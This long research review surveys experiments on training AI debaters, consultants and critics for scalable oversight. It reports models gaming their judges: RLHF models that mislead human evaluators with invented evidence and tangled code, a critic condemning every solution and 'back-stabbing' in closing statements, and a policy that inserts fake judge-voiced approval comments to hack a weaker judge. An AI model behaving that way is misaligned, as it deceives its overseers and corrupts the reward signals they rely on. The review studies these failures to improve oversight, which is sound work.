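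The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier studies, Khan and colleagues' and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The labels were the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, and about 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The model therefore learned to imitate human judges, whereas Radhakrishnan's judge was trained on the correct answers. The probability the model assigned to the winner's name was better calibrated than the confidence it wrote down, so the researchers used that probability.

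*NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), Arnesen's report on an earlier stage of this work, describes the effects of fine-tuning the judge in more detail. Accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The original judge did worse on this measure than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Fine-tuning also stopped two tricks from working on the judge. The original judge's error rate was ten percentage points higher when the debater with the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question with that answer, or finished with a line that imitated the judge's own verdict.

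This judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, which had 8 billion parameters. Its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The researchers informally tried weaker judges, which did little better than chance. The results therefore apply to a supervisor who lacks information, and provide little evidence about one who reasons less well than the debaters.

### Pairs of speeches from branching debates

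The debaters were trained from a version of Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight model, with a context window long enough for a whole story. Open models of this kind debate badly without fine-tuning. In the group's earlier work, some opened with "Good morning, judge" and hit the length limit before making an argument. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from Khan and colleagues' best-of-32 debater, so even before training on preference pairs, the model had learned partly from speeches selected from 32 candidates.

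Preference optimization needs two speeches that answer the same prompt and defend the same side, and an estimate of how good each one is. The researchers obtained these from branching debates. In each two-round debate, they chose one debater as the target and sampled two speeches from it at each of its turns. The opponent's opening speech was the same in both branches. Two openings, each with two follow-ups, produced four complete debates for the judge to score.

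In an invented example, the judge's final confidence in the target is 0.70 and 0.50 in the two debates that follow the target's first opening, and 0.41 and 0.39 in the two that follow its second. Each opening's value is the average of its branches, so the openings are worth 0.60 and 0.40. The debate yields three pairs, one made up of the two openings and one for the two follow-ups to each opening. Arnesen and colleagues did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained on these pairs, generated the same number again with the improved model, and then went back to the fine-tuned starting model and trained it on both sets together.

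### The loss function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. Any trained model therefore implies a reward for each speech, which depends on how much more likely the speech has become. The constant disappears when two speeches are compared. Ordinary DPO takes the winner of each pair and pushes its implied reward above the loser's.

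Ordinary DPO uses only the identity of the winner, but Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge's probabilities. Their modified loss is

L = H(P, P_θ) + α π_θ(y_w), with

P = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁)) and

P_θ = σ(β log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − β log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))).

Here y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, y_w is the better one, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model it should stay close to. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

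- P is the target, which says how strongly the model should prefer y₀. The reward r is the judge's expected confidence in the debater, and γ sets how sharply a difference in confidence becomes a preference. It was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy.
- P_θ is the preference that the model's current probabilities imply. A larger β, here 0.5, means that a smaller change in the model is enough to express a given preference.
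- H is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- The last term, with α = 0.005, is there to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms. The rest of the loss depends only on how the two speeches compare, so the model could satisfy it by making both less likely. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect when the loss is minimized, so the sign is probably a misprint.

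In the invented example, the openings are worth 0.60 and 0.40, so the target is σ(7 × 0.20), or 0.80. To match it, the model has to make the better opening about 16 times more likely, relative to the worse one, than the reference model does. For the follow-ups that scored 0.41 and 0.39, the target is 0.53, and a factor of 1.3 is enough. Ordinary DPO would set both targets at 1, which no finite change in the model could reach, and so would treat even a difference that could be noise as a decisive win.

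Using the judge's confidence in this way made the debaters stronger. In a trial with one round of training, models whose loss used the logarithm or the logit of the confidence won 67% and 71% of their debates, respectively, against a model trained with ordinary DPO. The model whose loss used the plain confidence narrowly beat both.

### Results for debaters and consultants

Arnesen and colleagues trained their models without using the correct answers, then tested checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) on 433 questions. The debater's win rate against the average checkpoint rose from 31% before preference training to 67% after it. In direct matches, the final debater beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final debater than with the starting one (p < 10⁻⁶).

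The effect is small, and its p-value may make it look more certain than it is. Four percentage points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts, too few to produce such a low p-value alone. The test presumably also includes other checkpoints or repeated debates on the same questions, which are not fully independent evidence.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge believed the starting consultant 36% of the time. The figure for the final consultant is 50% in the paper's results and 52% in its discussion. Judge accuracy did not change detectably.

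The judge's accuracy can stay constant while the kinds of mistakes it makes change. Suppose accuracy stayed at 68%, the average for single consultancy across checkpoints. With half the consultants defending wrong answers, a consultant win rate of 36% would mean that the judge believed 54% of the consultants who were right and 18% of those who were wrong. At a win rate of 50%, it would believe 68% of those who were right and 32% of those who were wrong. Consultants with wrong answers would win almost twice as often, and accuracy would hold steady only because the judge also rejected fewer right answers.

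This compensation was possible because the judge began by doubting consultants too much. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the judge had learned from human and GPT-4 consultants and found the small model's speeches weak or unfamiliar. In Khan and colleagues' inference-only experiments, where accuracy fell as consultants improved, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants about 90% of the time. The trained consultants never came close to that rate, so the flat trend does not show that accuracy would hold up if consultants were trained further.

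### How much comes from having an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues also measured accuracy with their two stronger baselines, ensembled consultancy, which averages scores, and double consultancy, which shows both cases together. All three forms of consultancy used the same trained consultant. When the starting debater could choose a side, it picked the right answer 66% of the time, and the table separates the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

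| Protocol | All questions | Debater picks the right answer | Debater picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, but seven of these do not require an opponent. Hearing a case for each answer adds four points, and comparing the cases side by side adds three more. The last two points separate debate from double consultancy, and nearly all of that difference comes from the harder questions in the right-hand column. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill on both the easier and the harder questions.

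The group's preliminary experiments had found no significant overall difference in judge accuracy between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). For *NYU Debate Training Update*, the researchers built 16 debaters from the open-weight models Llama-2-13B and Mixtral by varying the fine-tuning data, the number of samples for best-of-N and whether the model had gone through DPO. Each debate had one speech per side. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill in almost the same way under both protocols.

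In a one-speech debate, neither side can reply, so the judge sees the same format in both protocols, which can differ only in how the debaters were trained. Only one of the four underlying models was trained with DPO, so most of the differences in skill came from the choice of model, the data or selection. The upward trend therefore probably reflected better speeches in general. The same doubt applies to inference-only studies that report a similar trend without a double-consultancy baseline.

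Arnesen and colleagues later repeated the one-speech comparison with Llama-3 debaters and consultants trained for that format. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with either. From about halfway through, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. Since the format was identical, the difference must have come from what the models learned when the judge compared their speeches with an opponent's. This is the study's clearest evidence for training debaters, and inference-only experiments could not have produced it.

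### Why rebuttal seemed not to matter

With trained debaters, judges were as accurate with one speech per side as with two, although only the second speech could answer the opponent. Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had found the same with prompted debaters. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters did not really engage with each other or the judge did not benefit when they did.

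One of their published debates suggests that both could be true. The debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. Debater A says that they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and quotes a character, Reba, on building up a community and having many babies. Debater B says that they hope to make money, and quotes Grampa on his hundred million dollars. In the second round, A says that B has misinterpreted Grampa, B says that A has misinterpreted Reba, and both repeat their cases. These speeches are structured as rebuttals, but neither gives the judge a simple way to tell who has misread the story.

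Training may have given the debaters little incentive to improve. The judge rewarded a second speech for winning, so if a stock accusation won as often as a careful reply, the preference pairs would not have favoured the careful reply. An 8-billion-parameter model may also have written too few good rebuttals for training to reinforce. The researchers do not test either possibility.

### Quotation, repetition and a second judge

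After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more words quoted from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% less, though the amount varied so much between speeches that the difference was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first, even though the prompt asked for new material.

The judge may have improved because the debaters quoted more, since quotations were its only reliable information about the story. Radhakrishnan's experiment fits this explanation. His debaters became more persuasive without quoting more, and accuracy did not clearly rise with their skill. However, the two studies differ in their models, judges and training methods. If quotation explains the improvement, the result may not carry over to tasks where the judge can already see everything. On such tasks, Kenton and colleagues found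 little benefit from stronger prompted debaters.

Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, evaluate the same models. If a model has learned to argue well, a different judge should also find it more convincing, while a trick aimed at one judge may not work on another. Across debate checkpoints, win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. The correlation for consultancy was 0.51, which suggests that consultants had partly learned what appealed to the judge that trained them. The test is not very demanding, because GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, and it would miss a habit that fools both. Any research group that saves its checkpoints can run this check without knowing the correct answers.

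The study shows only a limited amount about debate as a training method. The researchers assigned the answers, so the debaters could not become more truthful by choosing better ones. Training was also fairly light, and the researchers warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with long arguments that an honest opponent cannot easily refute.

### Training an advocate on human approval

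Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied an advocate that chooses its own answer and faces no opponent. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to answer QuALITY questions and justify its answers, and a coding model of the same size to solve programming problems. The reward in each case was an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, it came from a reward model trained on either human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' study or general user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, it depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

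People then evaluated outputs the models had produced before and after training. Readers had the passage but only three minutes to reach a verdict. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
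| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers little or no more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more convincing errors, not from a different set of questions. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more skilfully and stopped contradicting itself. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, evaluators quickly saw that the original model's clearer program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but they accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

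As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, which was an early version of the verifiable-reward ceiling. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the reading results

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the earlier paper's code and found serious problems with its reading experiments. The reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw only its opening. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that opening. A model that cannot find the right answer can earn more reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues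 reproduced the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to Llama-3.1-8B and had it reason before answering. In the one setting they tested, which used the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward hacking. When they kept their other changes but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown whether the corrected model's remaining errors would be more persuasive.

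A longer version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they made the supervision flawed on purpose, since people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many developers shorten inputs to save computation. The first point is reasonable for the reward model, because judges in debate experiments cannot read the story either. But those judges have a tool that verifies quotations, and the debaters can read the whole text. The reading experiments lacked both safeguards, so they mostly show what happens when an advocate does not know the answer and its supervisor cannot check the evidence.

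The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. An opponent might have helped on the programming task, because it could have found a failing input for the evaluators to run. On the reading task, an opponent with the same shortened story would usually have had no better evidence.

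## Small reinforcement learning runs on open-weight debaters

Wen and colleagues' advocate chose its own answers but faced no critic. In 2026, Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model both to propose answers and to criticize them, usually with a weaker judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge became worse at recognizing correct ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train much smaller models in a different game, prover-estimator debate, but the models learned almost nothing.

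### Proposing, criticizing and deciding

Wells and colleagues wanted a game that could reward open-ended work, such as designing an experiment, where nobody supplies two candidate answers in advance. When each debater presented its own solution, the solutions were often essentially the same, and the debaters either agreed or argued about superficial details. The researchers therefore had one debater propose an answer and the other criticize it, a protocol they call Propose-Critique-Decide.

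In the two-phase version, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The four-phase version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and then a closing statement from the critic before the judge decides.

Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, played both debaters. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the Qwen model in another. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge never saw the reference answers, which the researchers used to measure proposer accuracy.

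They compared the two debate protocols with the single-player baseline, which they call consultancy, and with the verifiable-reward ceiling, the only run that trained on the reference answers. They expected consultancy to do worst because the judge's verdicts would be noisy and the proposer might learn to exploit them.

### Comparing responses within a role

The debate game is zero-sum, so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. At each training step, the model debated 64 questions eight times each, for a total of 512 debates. The training algorithm then compared each response's reward with the average reward for the same role on the same question. The difference, called the advantage, determined how much training raised or lowered the response's probability.

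Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and the proposer wins two of the eight debates on a question. The average proposer reward is −0.5, so each winning proposal has an advantage of 1.5 and each losing proposal has −0.5. The average critic reward is 0.5, so each winning critique has an advantage of 0.5 and each losing critique has −1.5. If all sixteen rewards were averaged together, the average would be zero, and each winning critique would have an advantage of 1 even though the critic was likely to win anyway. Averaging each role's rewards separately reduces this noise in the advantages.

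### Better answers and worse verdicts

With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs. Both debate runs finished between consultancy and the ceiling, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, accuracy also rose, but the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could do little to help.

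Judge accuracy, by contrast, fell sharply after the first 50 steps of the four-phase run with the Llama judge, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but the change was slower and smaller.

Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. Wells and colleagues call this a "spurious critique". In the four-phase game, the critic often used what they call a "back-stab", first agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attacking it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

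A proposer can still improve under such a judge. The following invented figures show how this can happen when 90% of the proposer's solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to attack everything | 90% | 40% | 87% |
| Afterwards | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |

By the end, the judge is wrong almost three times out of four, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Because training compares solutions to the same question, the proposer still gets more reward for correct solutions. But the reward has become less informative, because the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions has shrunk from 50 points to 15.

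This cannot continue indefinitely. If the judge accepted only 2% of solutions, all eight proposals would lose on about 85% of questions. Their advantages would all be zero, and the proposer would learn nothing from those questions. In a longer run, the critic's success might therefore have stopped the proposer from improving.

Before training, the researchers ran inference-only experiments, adjusting the prompts until the debaters behaved well and the proposer's reward correlated strongly with its accuracy. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth. After training began, better answers still earned the proposer more reward, but the critic stopped behaving well.

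### Why the critic attacked everything

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of the game. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and gets no reward for honesty. It also speaks last. They expect the same behaviour from other models and on other tasks, since neither flaw depends on Qwen or on mathematics.

They propose two changes, which they had not yet tested. The first is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. This would require someone to recognize a baseless critique, which the weak judge failed to do. The second is to have both debaters submit their final statements simultaneously. This should prevent the back-stab, but a critic could still make baseless attacks from the start. The researchers say they may end up playing "whack-a-mole", with subtler failures appearing after each repair.

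They also consider whether a dishonest critic matters. In deployment, a developer would normally use only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic could be acceptable as long as that answer improves. Google DeepMind researchers make the same argument in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, comparing the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. Their critic also learned to hack the judge, and they had to limit the length of its critiques.

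The argument is reasonable, but it depends on correct answers still winning more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues could check this because MATH has reference answers. On the research tasks they have in mind, a developer would see the judge reject most proposals but wouldn't know whether it still favoured the better ones.

### How much one set of runs can show

Each run used a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments gave consistent results, but they had not done a larger analysis. They had also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may explain some of debate's lead.

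The project also lacks a run with a fixed critic, so its results can't show whether training the critic helped the proposer, made no difference or held it back. Arcadia Alignment, which shares a researcher with this project, found no clear benefit from optimizing the critic in its best-of-N experiments. A trained critic that calls every solution wrong could plausibly be worse than a prompted one that sometimes judges a solution correct.

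In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team criticizes the choice of task because Qwen had nearly mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems artificially harder. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reason more briefly rather than learning new mathematics. That would help explain why even consultancy improved. It would not explain why debate did better than consultancy with the weak judge, but that difference is uncertain because the experiment used one seed and unequal prompts.

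The evidence about the critic is stronger because the critic became harsher with both judges, its tactics follow directly from the reward, and Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in larger runs. Wells and colleagues spent roughly $250 on each run. They have since moved to a cheaper training system and begun exploring protocols that compare two proposals.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Both of Wells and colleagues' protocols rely on the critic to identify what is wrong with a solution, but the critic may know that something is wrong without being able to find it. Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't. Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would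 have to factor x to find out which, and no known method can do that efficiently.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after encountering it in debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a protocol in which Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

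1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into several subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

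Alice's reward in each round is proportional to

s × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to randomly decide which subclaims are true, then sets v to 1 if the result supports the claim and 0 otherwise. In the last round, v is the judge's verdict. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's, and later rounds count for more. Alice also gets a small reward at the beginning if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

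Suppose Alice makes a true claim and Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of 0.20. Alice says this is too low and offers three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob rates each piece at 0.90, the claim is 97% likely by his own figures, and Alice gains 0.77 on average. To stay consistent with 0.20, he would have to rate each piece at about 0.29. Alice could then have the judge check one of them. The judge would find it true, so Bob would only have delayed being caught, and Alice would gain 0.71 in a round that counts for more.

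Now suppose Alice lies by offering ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently reject Alice's claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.10. Alice earns little because she cannot find a large error in his probabilities.

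### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her honest argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't affect the conclusion much. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρδ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4.

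Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under these conditions Alice answers almost all questions correctly at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to her best strategy given that Bob will respond as well as he can. If the argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but Bob can still prevent a dishonest Alice from profiting on average.

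Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on how much more grows rapidly with the number of subclaims, q. The bound contains a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Judging by this bound, the protocol is practical only when each claim has few subclaims.

An honest Alice is also guaranteed only a small reward, at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d measures the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, while a single error in the last round can be worth up to 1. The theorem describes the equilibrium and doesn't show that a training algorithm with noisy rewards would find it.

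*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a working training setup as the biggest empirical question and warns that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for training. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's view much about whether obfuscation is a problem. A judge could already ignore every argument that might be obfuscated to avoid being fooled, but the difficulty is accepting honest arguments that look the same. She also doubted that the protocol solved her original examples.

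Barnes also objected that the stability condition, as she understood it, excluded arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The definition above allows such an argument, with ρ equal to the number of steps, but the guaranteed reward then shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. In reply to another commenter, Irving added that Bob must know what Alice knows. This is plausible when both are copies of the same model, but not when Alice is much stronger.

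### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou tested the protocol on QuALITY questions. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, but had separate weights during training. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks to make the verdicts more reliable.

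Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. After every iteration, the estimator learned to match the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims by minimizing the Brier score. The prover trained once every five iterations with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The reward encouraged the prover to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct final answers. Training also included a KL penalty.

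As in the theory, this schedule lets the estimator adapt to the prover, but the rewards are different. In the original game, Bob loses exactly what Alice gains, and the judge decides only the last claim. Guan and Hou trained their estimator to learn from the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims rather than to win the game. They report that the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness, and that noise in the verdicts made the estimator's probabilities less accurate.

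The estimator barely improved. Its Brier score had fewer extreme values early in training than without training, but remained erratic. Its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model was almost flat.

Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one debate after the 3-billion-parameter model was trained, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 0.5, although it could read the story.

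### A prover that never changed

The KL divergence stayed flat, which means that the prover's behaviour hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way. The measurements therefore don't support the abstract's description of agents that converged to degenerate strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Training failed to get started, so the run isn't evidence that it led to a bad equilibrium.

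The paper argues that the failure is structural, caused by a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training rather than by small models or its implementation of the protocol. But the limitations it lists include model size, limited computing power, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in how to break down a claim. The prover also received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, so the training schedule alone could explain much of why it changed so little.

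The 8-billion-parameter run, which lasted 120 iterations over four days, is only modest evidence against model size as the explanation. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model of that size to debate, but they first fine-tuned it on thousands of example speeches. Guan and Hou instead started with an ordinary instruction-following model and expected it to discover useful decompositions from noisy rewards.

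The experiment also didn't test how the protocol handles obfuscation, the problem it was designed to solve. Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation or construct any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They describe direct-answer and conventional debate baselines but report results for neither, so there is no evidence that prover-estimator debate did worse than another method would have with the same models.

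A stronger test would need an estimator with reasonably accurate probabilities and a prover that can break a claim into relevant parts. If training then changed the prover substantially and the prover still won with false answers, the result would count against the protocol or the training method. Guan and Hou recommend a similar order for future studies, starting with reliable verdicts and an inference-only test of the prover's decompositions. Such a test might have revealed the incoherent subclaims before any reinforcement learning.

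## Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning experiments

Guan and Hou's models learned almost nothing, and Wells and colleagues' model had little room to improve at mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* avoids both difficulties. Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and others at Google DeepMind trained a far more capable model on mathematics problems that it often got wrong, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its answers got worse. With a critic trained alongside it, its accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there.

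### The task and the judge

The model being trained, called the policy, was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems came from a proprietary dataset and resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They were split evenly between training and validation. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

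In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate, Bob reads the solution and writes one critique before the judge decides. The same model plays both Alice and Bob with different prompts, and each player reasons privately before writing the text that the others see. Only the ceiling run used the reference answers for training, through an automatic answer checker that rewarded Alice.

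The judge's task is harder because it rules on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number, so even a judge that accepts Bob's objection may have to work out the answer itself. The researchers note that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

### Eight votes and a branching turn

The judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward r is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

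Averaging the judge's votes reduces the noise in the reward. If the judge would accept a given solution 75% of the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging can't correct errors that the judge makes every time, which are the ones a policy learns to exploit.

Critiques and rebuttals also have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A player that exceeds it loses reward in proportion to the excess. The limit doesn't apply to Alice's solution or to anyone's private reasoning.

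To decide which responses to reinforce, the researchers used a method they call prefix-then-diverge. For each problem, they picked one turn of the debate at random. The policy played the earlier turns once, wrote several alternative responses at the chosen turn, and played out the rest of the debate once from each. Only the alternatives at the chosen turn affected the training update. If that turn was Alice's solution, the policy wrote several solutions and one critique of each. If it was Bob's critique, the policy wrote one solution and several critiques of it.

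Every critique in such a group responds to the same solution, so differences in reward reflect the critiques and the judge's remaining noise. In Wells and colleagues' runs, each critique responded to a different solution, so a critic could score well just because the solution was bad. Alice's reward is noisier because each of her solutions gets only one critique.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

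In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the truth steadily declined. Alice's accuracy on validation problems rose to an early peak and then fell.

These three curves fit together as follows. Let a be the share of Alice's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Her average reward is then

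a × t + (1 − a) × f.

In an invented example, a starts at 72%, t at 95% and f at 50%, which gives a reward of 0.82 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.53. If a falls to 66% while t rises to 98% and f to 85%, the reward rises to 0.94 but the coefficient falls to 0.25. Alice gets a higher reward for worse answers because the judge now accepts most of the wrong ones.

In debate, the judge's correlation with the truth lasted much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. The researchers consider this stability more important than the height of the peak. On tasks without reference answers, nobody can see when accuracy begins to fall, so they can't know when to stop a run like the baseline.

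The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone would delay hacking. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them shows how the baseline would behave at the lower rate. But a slower baseline should still decline after its peak, only more gradually, whereas debate stayed level for more than half the run. Running the baseline at the lower learning rate would be an easy way to settle whether slower learning explains the difference.

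### Recovering 45% of the gap

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer checker (ceiling) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The headline figure compares debate's gain over the baseline with the largest gain that seemed possible:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

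This ratio is imprecise because its numerator and denominator are both small. Taken at face value, the confidence bounds in the table are compatible with a recovered share of about 17% to 74%. The ceiling is also based on a single run.

The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was truly higher than the baseline's. They warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats every attempted solution as an independent trial, while the policy may attempt the same problem several times and those attempts tend to succeed or fail together. They give no corrected figure. If the correlation reduced the effective sample size to a quarter of the number of attempts, the same two-point difference would give a probability of about 93%.

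The comparison uses the point in each run where true accuracy was highest. This favours the baseline, since a developer without reference answers could not have known to stop there. It may also favour debate slightly, because a run that stays near its peak has more chances to produce a high score by luck. The four debate runs used different word limits or prompts, and the researchers pooled the runs after checking that they behaved similarly.

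Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, since the policy, the dataset and the training algorithm are all proprietary.

### What Alice learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to fill solutions with comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, declaring that the logic was sound. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all solutions by 60% of the way through. Alice also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge's weights never changed.

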